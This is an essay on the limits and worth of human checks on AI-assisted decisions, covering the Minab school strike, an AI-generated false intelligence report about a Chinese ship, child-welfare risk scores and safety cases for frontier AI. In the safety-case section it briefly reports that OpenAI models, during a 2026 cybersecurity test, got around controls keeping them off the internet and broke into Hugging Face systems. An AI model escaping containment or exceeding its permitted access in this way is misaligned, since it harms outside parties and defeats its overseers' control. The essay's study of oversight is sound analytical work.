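On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The evidence that the missile was American is strong. ProPublica describes a video, which the research group Bellingcat authenticated, of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran in March and said in June, "I don't think it was us."

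Casualty figures differ, and nobody has published a complete list of the dead. A UN fact-finding mission found that more than 150 people died, including about 120 children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The mission attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to two American strikes. One of those strikes killed 22 people in another town, which implies at least 156 deaths in Minab. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof reported at least 175 in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026).

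The UN mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and that the damage did not come from a stray missile or an attack on the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings. If the mission is right about the point of impact, the missile hit where it was aimed and the error was in choosing the target.

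Bloomberg published an investigation of that choice in September, based partly on accounts from officials familiar with the Pentagon's own inquiry. Chennamkulath (2026) summarises those accounts in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The school stood on land that had once belonged to the military compound, and US databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images taken years before the attack showed a playground, sports markings, and walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the compound. At least some analysts had noticed the changes, but nobody had entered them in the main targeting database. The officials also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

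The Los Angeles Times reported a similar sequence. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, investigators found that nobody had read an analyst's note and that the military's systems did not exchange information.

The analyst had the time and the right images to catch the error long before the strike, but the organisation lost the correction. Under the catch-rate formula, anyone who later relied on the targeting database had almost no chance of noticing the error, however carefully they read the entry. An extra hour would have helped only if the reviewer had spent it looking at recent images or searching for the analyst's note. A second reviewer using the same database would have helped little, because both would have seen the same false entry.

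The Pentagon had not published its findings on the Minab school strike by 26 November, according to Newsweek's "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. Citing CNN, it also reports that a related intelligence review was delayed. An American official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold the report until after the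 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months.

### A thousand targets in a day

The school was one of about 1,000 targets that the United States struck on the first day of the war, in a campaign that relied on the Maven Smart System. The American software company Palantir makes Maven for the Pentagon. The system combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Defense One (2026) lists its core functions as generating targets, matching them with munitions and assessing the damage afterwards. To generate targets, Maven cross-references several sources, including the Defense Intelligence Agency's military databases, so it can pass on an old error in a database.

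One thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but the review of each target could have taken longer. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour for each, and planners may have prepared many of the targets long before the war. The school was a fixed target, and the United States and Israel chose when to attack, so the military could have examined it in the preceding weeks. The compressed timeline that officials described was therefore at least partly the military's own choice.

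Even a very good database produces errors at this volume. If one record in 1,000 wrongly describes a civilian building as military, a day with 1,000 targets will include one such building on average. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* similarly argues that automation could cause deadly errors at scale because it increases the number of possible strikes. Reviewers may also miss errors this rare because they expect to find nothing wrong with almost every target.

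How much AI contributed at Minab remains in dispute. Semafor's sources blame people, and its article calls the initial rush to blame AI mistaken. Bloomberg's sources list reliance on AI systems among several causes. Both accounts could be true, since people could have left the record out of date and software could then have helped move the target through the process quickly. The public evidence does not show whether Maven proposed the school or only processed a target that people had already listed. If Maven proposed it, reviewers may have deferred to a machine, but if people had already listed it, the strike would be little evidence of automation bias.

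Reports also differ on what the thousand targets were. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude model, then part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Keating, citing Bloomberg, writes that the military struck 1,000. The similar figures don't show that reviewers approved every suggestion, because they are round numbers from different reports and may not describe the same targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, "Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...", June 2026).

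"Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (Outlook India, September 2026) reports that Palantir denies responsibility, saying there is no evidence its software was at fault. That may be true in the narrow sense that Maven correctly displayed what the database contained. Whether it is an adequate defence depends on whether a targeting system should check the age of its records before recommending a strike based on them.

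At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning matches the concern about pace, but the better-documented failure at Minab is that the correct information never reached the targeting database. A slower process would have given people a chance to find that information, but it would not have ensured that anyone looked for it.

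### What changed afterwards

The changes after the strike rely on more automation as well as stricter procedures. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Keating describes Palantir upgrades meant to make Maven recheck the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation.

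The new software checks are a sensible response to a stale record. Software can compare the date of every entry with the date of the latest satellite image, without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. But the comparison has to use information from outside the original record, or it will confirm the same mistake. The software must also identify objects correctly. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and the Air Force Times cites, Maven's accuracy at identifying objects was about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Those figures are old, and current models may do much better, but neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published a test of the new checks.

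The Pentagon had also been cutting the staff who worked to prevent civilian deaths. Under a plan adopted in 2022, it had created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and assigned specialists to help commanders understand where civilians were and learn from past mistakes. American newspapers reported in March 2025 that the department was moving to close the centre and a related policy office. These specialists might have noticed that analysts' corrections were not reaching the targeting database. Nobody has shown that they would have caught the entry for this school, so the cuts are only a plausible contributing factor.

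American forces made similar mistakes before they had Maven in its present form. Crootof compares Minab with two strikes in Afghanistan. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz and killed at least 42 people. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew did not know this. In August 2021, a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Operators had followed a white Toyota for about eight hours and mistaken the driver's ordinary errands for preparations for a bombing. The Air Force's inspector general attributed the mistake to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns.

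In Kunduz, as in Minab, the organisation knew something that the people carrying out the attack did not. The Kabul strike is harder to explain by a lack of time alone. Eight hours of observation gave the operators more evidence, but they interpreted it to fit what they already believed. Neither the Kunduz nor the Kabul strike required an AI recommendation, so removing the machine would not restore reliable human judgment, and Santoro would presumably agree.

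### The Chinese ship

Two days after the congressional hearing, CNN reported an AI error that people had caught. During the war with Iran, a US intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials discovered the report was wrong. CNN cited four people familiar with the incident, one of whom said it "almost started a war".

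*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. The familiar format apparently made the conclusion look like ordinary analysis. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

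The first human check failed here. The analyst was free to compare the chatbot's answer with the manifest, and no published account suggests that there were only seconds to do so. Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias, which is plausible, but he acknowledges that CNN's report does not explain exactly how the analyst reached the conclusion. The analyst may never have looked at the evidence, or may have seen a contradiction and sided with the chatbot, which would be a different kind of carelessness. Jacquelyn Schneider, a researcher at Stanford's Hoover Institution and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that poor intelligence officers had always failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the information came from.

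The later check worked, though it came near the last possible moment and a mistake could have led to a conflict between two nuclear powers. This counts against any claim that late human checks are useless when the stakes are highest.

The officials examined the underlying intelligence rather than just approving or rejecting a recommendation on a screen, so they had something to compare the report with. An overseer who had seen only the finished report would have had little reason to object. The officials also had time, since a cargo ship moves slowly and postponing a boarding usually does little harm. The incident therefore fits the narrower form of Santoro's argument, in which time and independent information matter more than the stakes.

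It is not known why the officials looked again. Perhaps a rule required them to verify the source before an operation against a Chinese vessel, or one person happened to be suspicious. A rule would probably catch the next such error, but without one, there might be nobody suspicious enough to check. According to Schuler, different parts of the military use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) notes that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. The sources also warned that pressure for speed could lead analysts to accept AI conclusions without enough checking.

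### Catches that nobody counts

Journalists and official inquiries mostly examine attacks that went badly wrong or nearly did. When a reviewer rejects a bad target, the rejection usually goes unreported, so a list of known failures can make human review look worse than it is. Militaries also keep some failures secret, which can make review look better than it is, and nobody outside the military can say which effect is larger.

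None of these cases provides a catch rate. Even the Patriot inquiries, the most complete of these investigations, did not publish how many false tracks crews correctly refused to engage. Lavender has a disputed error rate but no published record of the targets reviewers rejected. The ship case is one success among an unknown number of similar reports. Premise 4 also requires a comparison with human checks in lower-stakes settings, which these cases cannot provide.

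These cases more clearly support the claim that the conditions in premise 2 occur in war, although not always for the reason Santoro gives. The Patriot crew had a minute because they believed a missile was coming. If the reports about Lavender and Minab are right, commanders created much of the time pressure themselves by demanding more targets or a faster campaign. They could relieve that pressure by striking fewer targets, though at some military disadvantage.

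Minab suggests that a targeting system needs a reliable way to pass corrections from the analyst who notices an error to everyone who uses the data. It is weak evidence on whether people or machines make better final checks, because both had access to the same false record. The incident repository proposed in the draft US defence bill could help investigators find where corrections fail to get through. If it also recorded which targets reviewers rejected and why, the military could begin to measure how often human review works.

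## Where human checks work and what a weak one is worth

A fault in a Pennsylvania child-protection system left a record of what people did both when the machine was right and when it was wrong, which the military cases lack. The child-protection case also has high stakes, usually without the time pressure of combat. Dismissing a report that a child is in danger can be fatal, but the person who decides usually has time to read the file.

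### Grave decisions without a countdown

In August 2016, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began showing its child-welfare hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for the families callers reported. The staff decide whether a social worker should investigate. In the highest-risk cases, the software labels an investigation "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval to decline it. The county later discovered that the software had miscalculated some of its inputs, partly by recording zeros where a family had a history, so some of the scores staff saw were too low or too high.

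In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been. Staff coped well with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group and 15 per cent of the others, which suggests the staff had chosen well. The staff's decisions also followed the scores more closely after the tool was introduced than before, so they were not simply ignoring it.

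Staff did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 57 per cent of the cases that the software had labelled mandatory by mistake, compared with 66 per cent of all cases labelled mandatory.

De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the staff's access to the call itself and to county records that still showed the correct history. Staff also had time to look, and they had learned the job before the score existed, an advantage newer colleagues would lack. However, most of the errors were small, and a score counted as "wrong" only if it differed from what the model should have produced, even though that intended prediction could also be wrong.

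Giving people time to check a decision does not by itself make the check good. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites evidence from several parts of the United States that judges often override algorithms that recommend releasing defendants before trial. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In Allegheny County, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that differences in how staff followed the tool added to racial disparities.

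Drug approval shows what a slow check can do when the reviewer has the power to demand evidence. In 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Under the law at the time, approval followed automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected, so its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, was in effect on the loop. She found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the time doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects in late 1961, she had kept it off the American market for more than a year. Kelsey was reviewing a company's claims rather than a machine's output. She did not know about the birth defects when she first objected, but she could still block the drug because the company had not shown that it was safe.

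These cases weaken premise 4 as a claim about stakes. A mistake about a child or a drug can be fatal, yet people caught some of the errors because they had time to check and information from outside the system.

### Petrov's few minutes

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a command centre for Soviet early-warning satellites when the system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. He had only a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he told them it was a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

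Petrov later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system. Ground radar had not confirmed an attack, although it could detect missiles only later in their flight. His most useful information was therefore the idea he already had, before the alarm sounded, of what an attack would look like.

In his Modern War Institute article, Santoro argues that if cues are systematic enough to guide a person's judgment, engineers can in principle build them into a model. Petrov's main cue fits this argument, since a rule that treats an attack by five missiles as suspicious is easy to write. But somebody has to think of the rule beforehand, and the designers of the warning system evidently had not. Petrov could still use knowledge that nobody had realised the system would need.

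The Petrov case shows that human checks can work when the stakes are highest and time is short, but not how often they do. Petrov said afterwards that he had been far from certain, and a different officer might have passed the warning on. He was also not the last check, since his superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate. If the missiles had been real, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a correct warning, with disastrous results.

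### When people improve on the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did much better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average performances divided by the typical spread of performance.

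The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
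| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a human check is less reliable when an organisation adopted the system because it outperforms its staff. Bainbridge made the same argument about process operators in 1983.

The average may not show how well oversight works. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is a different task from stopping an occasional action by a system that otherwise runs itself. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall loss. But it cites a study by Liu and colleagues on three hard tasks in which the examples differed from the AI's training data. People working with the AI also failed to beat the AI alone on those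 tasks, which supports Santoro's point that novelty is hard for people too.

Newer AI has not changed the pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

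The physician Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors drew on such results in an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA. They argued that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, having a physician correct it will probably make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that they also cite a review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. Most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, and two of the essay's authors have business interests in medical AI.

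All these averages weight every error equally. A reviewer who rejects ten correct outputs and stops one fatal mistake lowers the system's accuracy but may still be well worth having.

### Whether accountability makes people check

High stakes might also improve a check by making people more careful. Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from volunteers with little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed the bias and four that did not. The four that did not show it all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the other nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. This pattern fits the Allegheny result, but the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions about mammograms were also doing tasks that fitted their work.

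Making people accountable sometimes works. It had no significant effect on the airline pilots whom Mosier and colleagues tested, but in 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students in a flight simulation made fewer automation errors if they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins notes in a thesis that there is little research on this. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, an experiment due to run until December 2027, may help because it varies people's accountability for the AI's errors separately from their trust in it.

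How well people check an AI depends partly on what they are accountable for. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders, with an AI predicting which borrowers would default. They were more likely to override the AI when an explanation showed that it penalised borrowers who were female or not white. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. An overseer whose pay depends on results may prefer not to know about a fault that would be expensive to correct.

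The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one if the correction took extra work. An employer can make rejecting an output as quick as accepting it, which is easier than strengthening a reviewer's sense of duty.

### What a weak check is worth

A check can be unreliable and still worth having, because its value also depends on how much harm each error does. Let *p* be the machine's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *L* the cost of an error that gets through. Let *f* be the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects and *M* the cost of each such false override. The check reduces expected harm if

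*p* × *c* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M*

Suppose the machine errs in 1 per cent of cases and each error does 100 units of harm. The reviewer catches only 30 per cent of the errors and rejects 5 per cent of the correct outputs, and each of those rejections does 5 units of harm. The first two rows of the table show that this poor check still slightly lowers the average harm per output, before counting the reviewer's pay.

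| | Errors that get through | False overrides | Total harm per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check, 1% error rate | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Check, 1% error rate | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Check, 1.4% error rate | 0.98 | 0.25 | 1.23 |

If each error costs 1,000 instead of 100, the same check lowers the harm per output from 10 to 7.25. A much better reviewer, who catches 80 per cent of errors that cost only 10 each, prevents 0.08 of harm per output but causes 0.25, so that check does more harm than good. Santoro may be right that human checks are least reliable where the stakes are highest, but that does not mean they are least valuable there.

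But high stakes can also make a false override more harmful. In the original example, the check does more harm than good once the harm from a false override exceeds about 6. A hospital that repeats a scan loses an hour, while an air-defence crew that refuses to fire at a real missile may be killed.

In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode correct AI advice in 20.8 per cent of trials and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent, so more than two in three overrides were mistakes. A check like this is worthwhile only if following wrong advice does more than about twice as much harm as rejecting correct advice. More detailed advice and explanations made people follow the AI more often, but did not help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

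A human check helps most when the machine is often wrong. Michigan's unemployment agency used an algorithm called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong without human review and 44 per cent were wrong with it. If the reviewed cases had been the same mix as the unreviewed ones, and reviewers had kept every correct accusation, they would have removed about 94 per cent of the false ones. The cases probably differed, so the real figure could be much lower. Even with review, nearly half of the accusations were false, which is a good reason to shut a system down.

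### How a check can increase the harm

The calculation so far assumes that adding a reviewer does not change the machine. In the last row of the table, designers rely on the reviewer and let the error rate rise from 1 to 1.4 per cent. The harm rises to 1.23, which is more than it would be with no reviewer and the original error rate.

A much smaller change, from 100 machine errors in 10,000 outputs to about 108, would be enough to cancel the benefit with this reviewer. With a reviewer who caught 80 per cent of the errors, the error rate could almost quadruple before the check made things worse. Relying on a human check is therefore most dangerous when the check is weak.

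Green makes a related argument about governments that rely on a person to judge a particular output when an algorithm produces it, as in Santoro's last-minute check. He concludes that people mostly cannot provide the oversight that policies call for. He argues that requiring it makes flawed algorithms look safe enough to adopt and shifts responsibility from the officials who chose the system to the staff who use it.

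One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a score of a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court relied on judges to use their discretion, and upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score has no use if it may only accompany decisions judges would have made anyway, and it can't improve decisions without influencing them.

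There is reasonable evidence that a human reviewer makes people more comfortable with AI. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, finds strong support for this effect and much less for the claim that the reviewer reduces risk. Nobody seems to have measured how much developers or officials lower their standards for a system because a person will check it. The 1.4 per cent figure is only an illustration.

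MIDAS is a partial counterexample to Green's argument, because Michigan used a terrible system even where no human reviewer made it look safe. Abolishing human checks would therefore not necessarily make officials look harder at what they buy. Green does not propose abolishing them. He wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before they use it.

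### Other jobs for people

Judging a check only by the errors it catches assumes that this is what the person is for. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely say what they want the human to do, and list nine possible roles:

| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix factual errors, bias and decisions that do not suit the circumstances |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it fails |
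| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision |
| Dignitary | Show respect by having a person decide |
| Accountability | Be answerable for the result |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk |
| Friction | Slow the system down |
| Warm body | Keep a job for a human |
| Interface | Help people use the system |

People are best suited to adding friction, because their slowness is then an advantage. A rule that a person must approve every share trade would slow high-frequency trading even if the approver never rejected one. People can also correct a system's output when they have relevant information that the system lacks. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that recommends an operation on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness can correct that recommendation without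 being better than the software at predicting risk.

Some of the other roles are easy to fill badly. A person who signs whatever the machine produces cannot honestly explain the decision, and shows little respect for the people it affects. A person who is there to provide resilience also faces Bainbridge's problem, because they have to take over a system they have not been controlling.

A person who can only stop the machine is in an especially difficult position. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) argue that this passive role encourages fatigue and automation bias, and that the person may lack the courage to intervene. They prefer arrangements in which the machine prompts a person for input at several stages. For example, a driver might choose when to leave, which roads to avoid and where to stop, instead of accepting or rejecting a finished route. Such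 arrangements don't help when a decision has to be made in seconds. The argument is theoretical, but it is consistent with the better results that Vaccaro and colleagues found when people and AI divided the work.

Hearing appeals is more promising. The reviewer usually has more time, and the person appealing brings information that the machine lacked. Errors are also more common among appealed decisions than among all decisions. Suppose an agency gets 100 of 10,000 decisions wrong, and half of the people it wronged appeal, along with 2 per cent of everyone else. The reviewer then sees 248 appeals, of which 50, or about one in five, are justified.

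The errors against the other 50 people remain uncorrected. Green notes that many people lack the knowledge or the means to ask for a review. MIDAS sent its questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often did not monitor, then began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who did not answer. An appeal also comes after the decision, so it cannot help someone a missile has killed.

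People can also stop a whole programme after reviewing its overall results. In August 2020, the British government cancelled an algorithm for awarding school-leaving grades in England four days after the results came out. Pupils had missed their exams because of the pandemic, and the algorithm had set about 39 per cent of A-level grades below their teachers' assessments. Any single low grade could have been correct, but the pattern across schools and the protests that followed were hard to ignore.

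### Whether Santoro's monitor can stay vigilant

In his Modern War Institute article, Santoro wants to give soldiers a version of this job, as "vigilant monitors of system performance" who use assistive technology to notice when a system drifts from its expected behaviour. For city services and emergencies, he also asks managers to be "ever vigilant". But people find it hard to stay vigilant when failures are rare. In the heart-sound experiment, few participants mentioned without prompting that the software had become less reliable.

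The assistive technology may not help as much as he hopes. In Skitka's first experiment, students with an automated aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without one. The aided students were also no better at the joystick task and found the experiment just as difficult, so the aid did not free their attention for other work. A soldier whose software monitors for drift may likewise stop looking for anything the software does not report.

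Looking for drift has an advantage over judging single outputs, because evidence accumulates and a computer can count it. Suppose inspectors check 200 outputs a day from a system that normally errs 1 per cent of the time, and investigate if they find at least seven errors on any day. They would have a false alarm about once in 230 days. If the error rate jumped to 5 per cent, they would have an 88 per cent chance of noticing on the first day. Nobody has to monitor the system continuously, but the inspectors still have to check each sampled output carefully.

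This works well for benefit claims or medical scans, where inspectors can find out the right answer. In a war, it may take weeks to learn who was in a building, and no one may ever find out. A count also shows only changes in the error rate, so it would miss a fault that was there from the start, and a single false record, such as the one for the school in Minab, would barely affect it. Counting can also be too slow. In the war with Iran, a count at the end of the first day would have come after about 1,000 strikes.

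## Evidence gathered before deployment

Critics of last-minute checks want developers and buyers to show that a system is safe enough before anyone relies on it. People would still judge the system, but they would have weeks instead of seconds. However, the worst failures may be too rare or too strange to appear in a test.

### Certifying weapons in advance

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed this approach for weapons in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons want to keep such weapons under "meaningful human control". Cummings objects that people interpret the phrase very differently. It could mean that a person launches the weapon, perhaps from thousands of miles away, or watches it until impact and can abort. The person watching would face the time pressure and overload that make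 errors likely, so she considers this kind of control an illusion. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), reliance on the phrase is also a major reason more than a dozen years of international talks have produced no common rules.

Cummings wants "meaningful human certification" instead, at two levels. A senior decision maker certifies that a target is legitimate and sets the conditions for attacking it. The manufacturer and the military branch buying the weapon must prove that the weapon can identify and engage such targets better than people would in similar circumstances. She thought the Tomahawk missile already met this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets, but that no weapon relying on machine learning to recognise moving or unexpected targets came close to meeting it.

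Her two main examples show why both levels matter. In 1994, American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. A weapon that identified aircraft better than pilots do might have prevented this. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates and reviewers had missed the mistake, so a better bomb would have hit the same building. Minab resembles Belgrade in that the error apparently lay in the targeting database, so certifying the missile would not have helped.

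Proving that a weapon is better than people is hard. Cummings admitted that engineers did not know how to test such systems for errors. Image-recognition software could identify a school bus standing normally but fail when the bus lay on its side, as vehicles on a battlefield often do. In 2019 she considered driverless cars deeply flawed for the same reason, though their safety record in cities has since made that judgment outdated. A "better than human" standard also requires measuring how often people get the same decisions wrong, and armed forces publish few such figures.

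### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The argument has to explain why the evidence supports the claim. For heart-sound software, the claim might be that doctors can safely use it to screen adults in a quiet clinic. The argument would then cover how often the software is wrong and what doctors do when it is wrong. Testing the software alone would provide no evidence about what doctors do.

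*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that AI companies produce and share safety cases, and that governments consider using them to judge compliance with future rules. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes layered safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

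The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards, and that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. During research, the company relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model. When staff later use the model, it has access to the internet, internal messages and source code, so isolation protects much less and behavioral tests matter more.

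OpenAI tightened these requirements after one of its own tests caused harm. Testing can put outsiders at risk even before a model is deployed. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Safety engineers have long worried about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already believes. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case's writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed serious hazards that a careful analysis would have found.

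Feakins and colleagues think that much of the work on safety cases for AI encourages this mistake, because it starts when a finished model is ready for release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers reduced the hazards throughout its design, not because aircraft didn't crash during testing. They want a safety case to begin with the first design decisions and continue until the system goes out of use. OpenAI's guidelines partly do this by covering training, but they are too new to have much of a track record.

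A company that writes its own safety case has an interest in finding it convincing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has also asked Congress to require independent assessment and evaluation before deployment. A legal requirement would give assessors a firmer position than an invitation from the company.

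### Testing people and the AI together

Joint testing examines people and the AI as a team, including on cases where the AI is wrong. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) presents a version called Joint Activity Testing, in an article by its developers. Their largest example, which appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, involved 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. The study compared four conditions:

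1. no AI assistance
2. a percentage from the AI predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
3. the patient's vital signs with AI annotations marking the relevant data
4. both the prediction and the annotations

Participants performed well if they showed high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others. Compared with working alone, they did 53 to 67 per cent better when the AI's predictions were most correct and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect than the predictions.

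These percentages measure the change in participants' concern relative to how well they had distinguished emergencies from other cases without AI, not the number of mistakes. Suppose unaided nurses rate emergencies three points higher than other cases on average. A 100 per cent loss is then a three-point shift in the wrong direction, which makes emergencies look no more worrying than other cases. A 120 per cent loss is a 3.6-point shift, which makes emergencies look less worrying than other cases.

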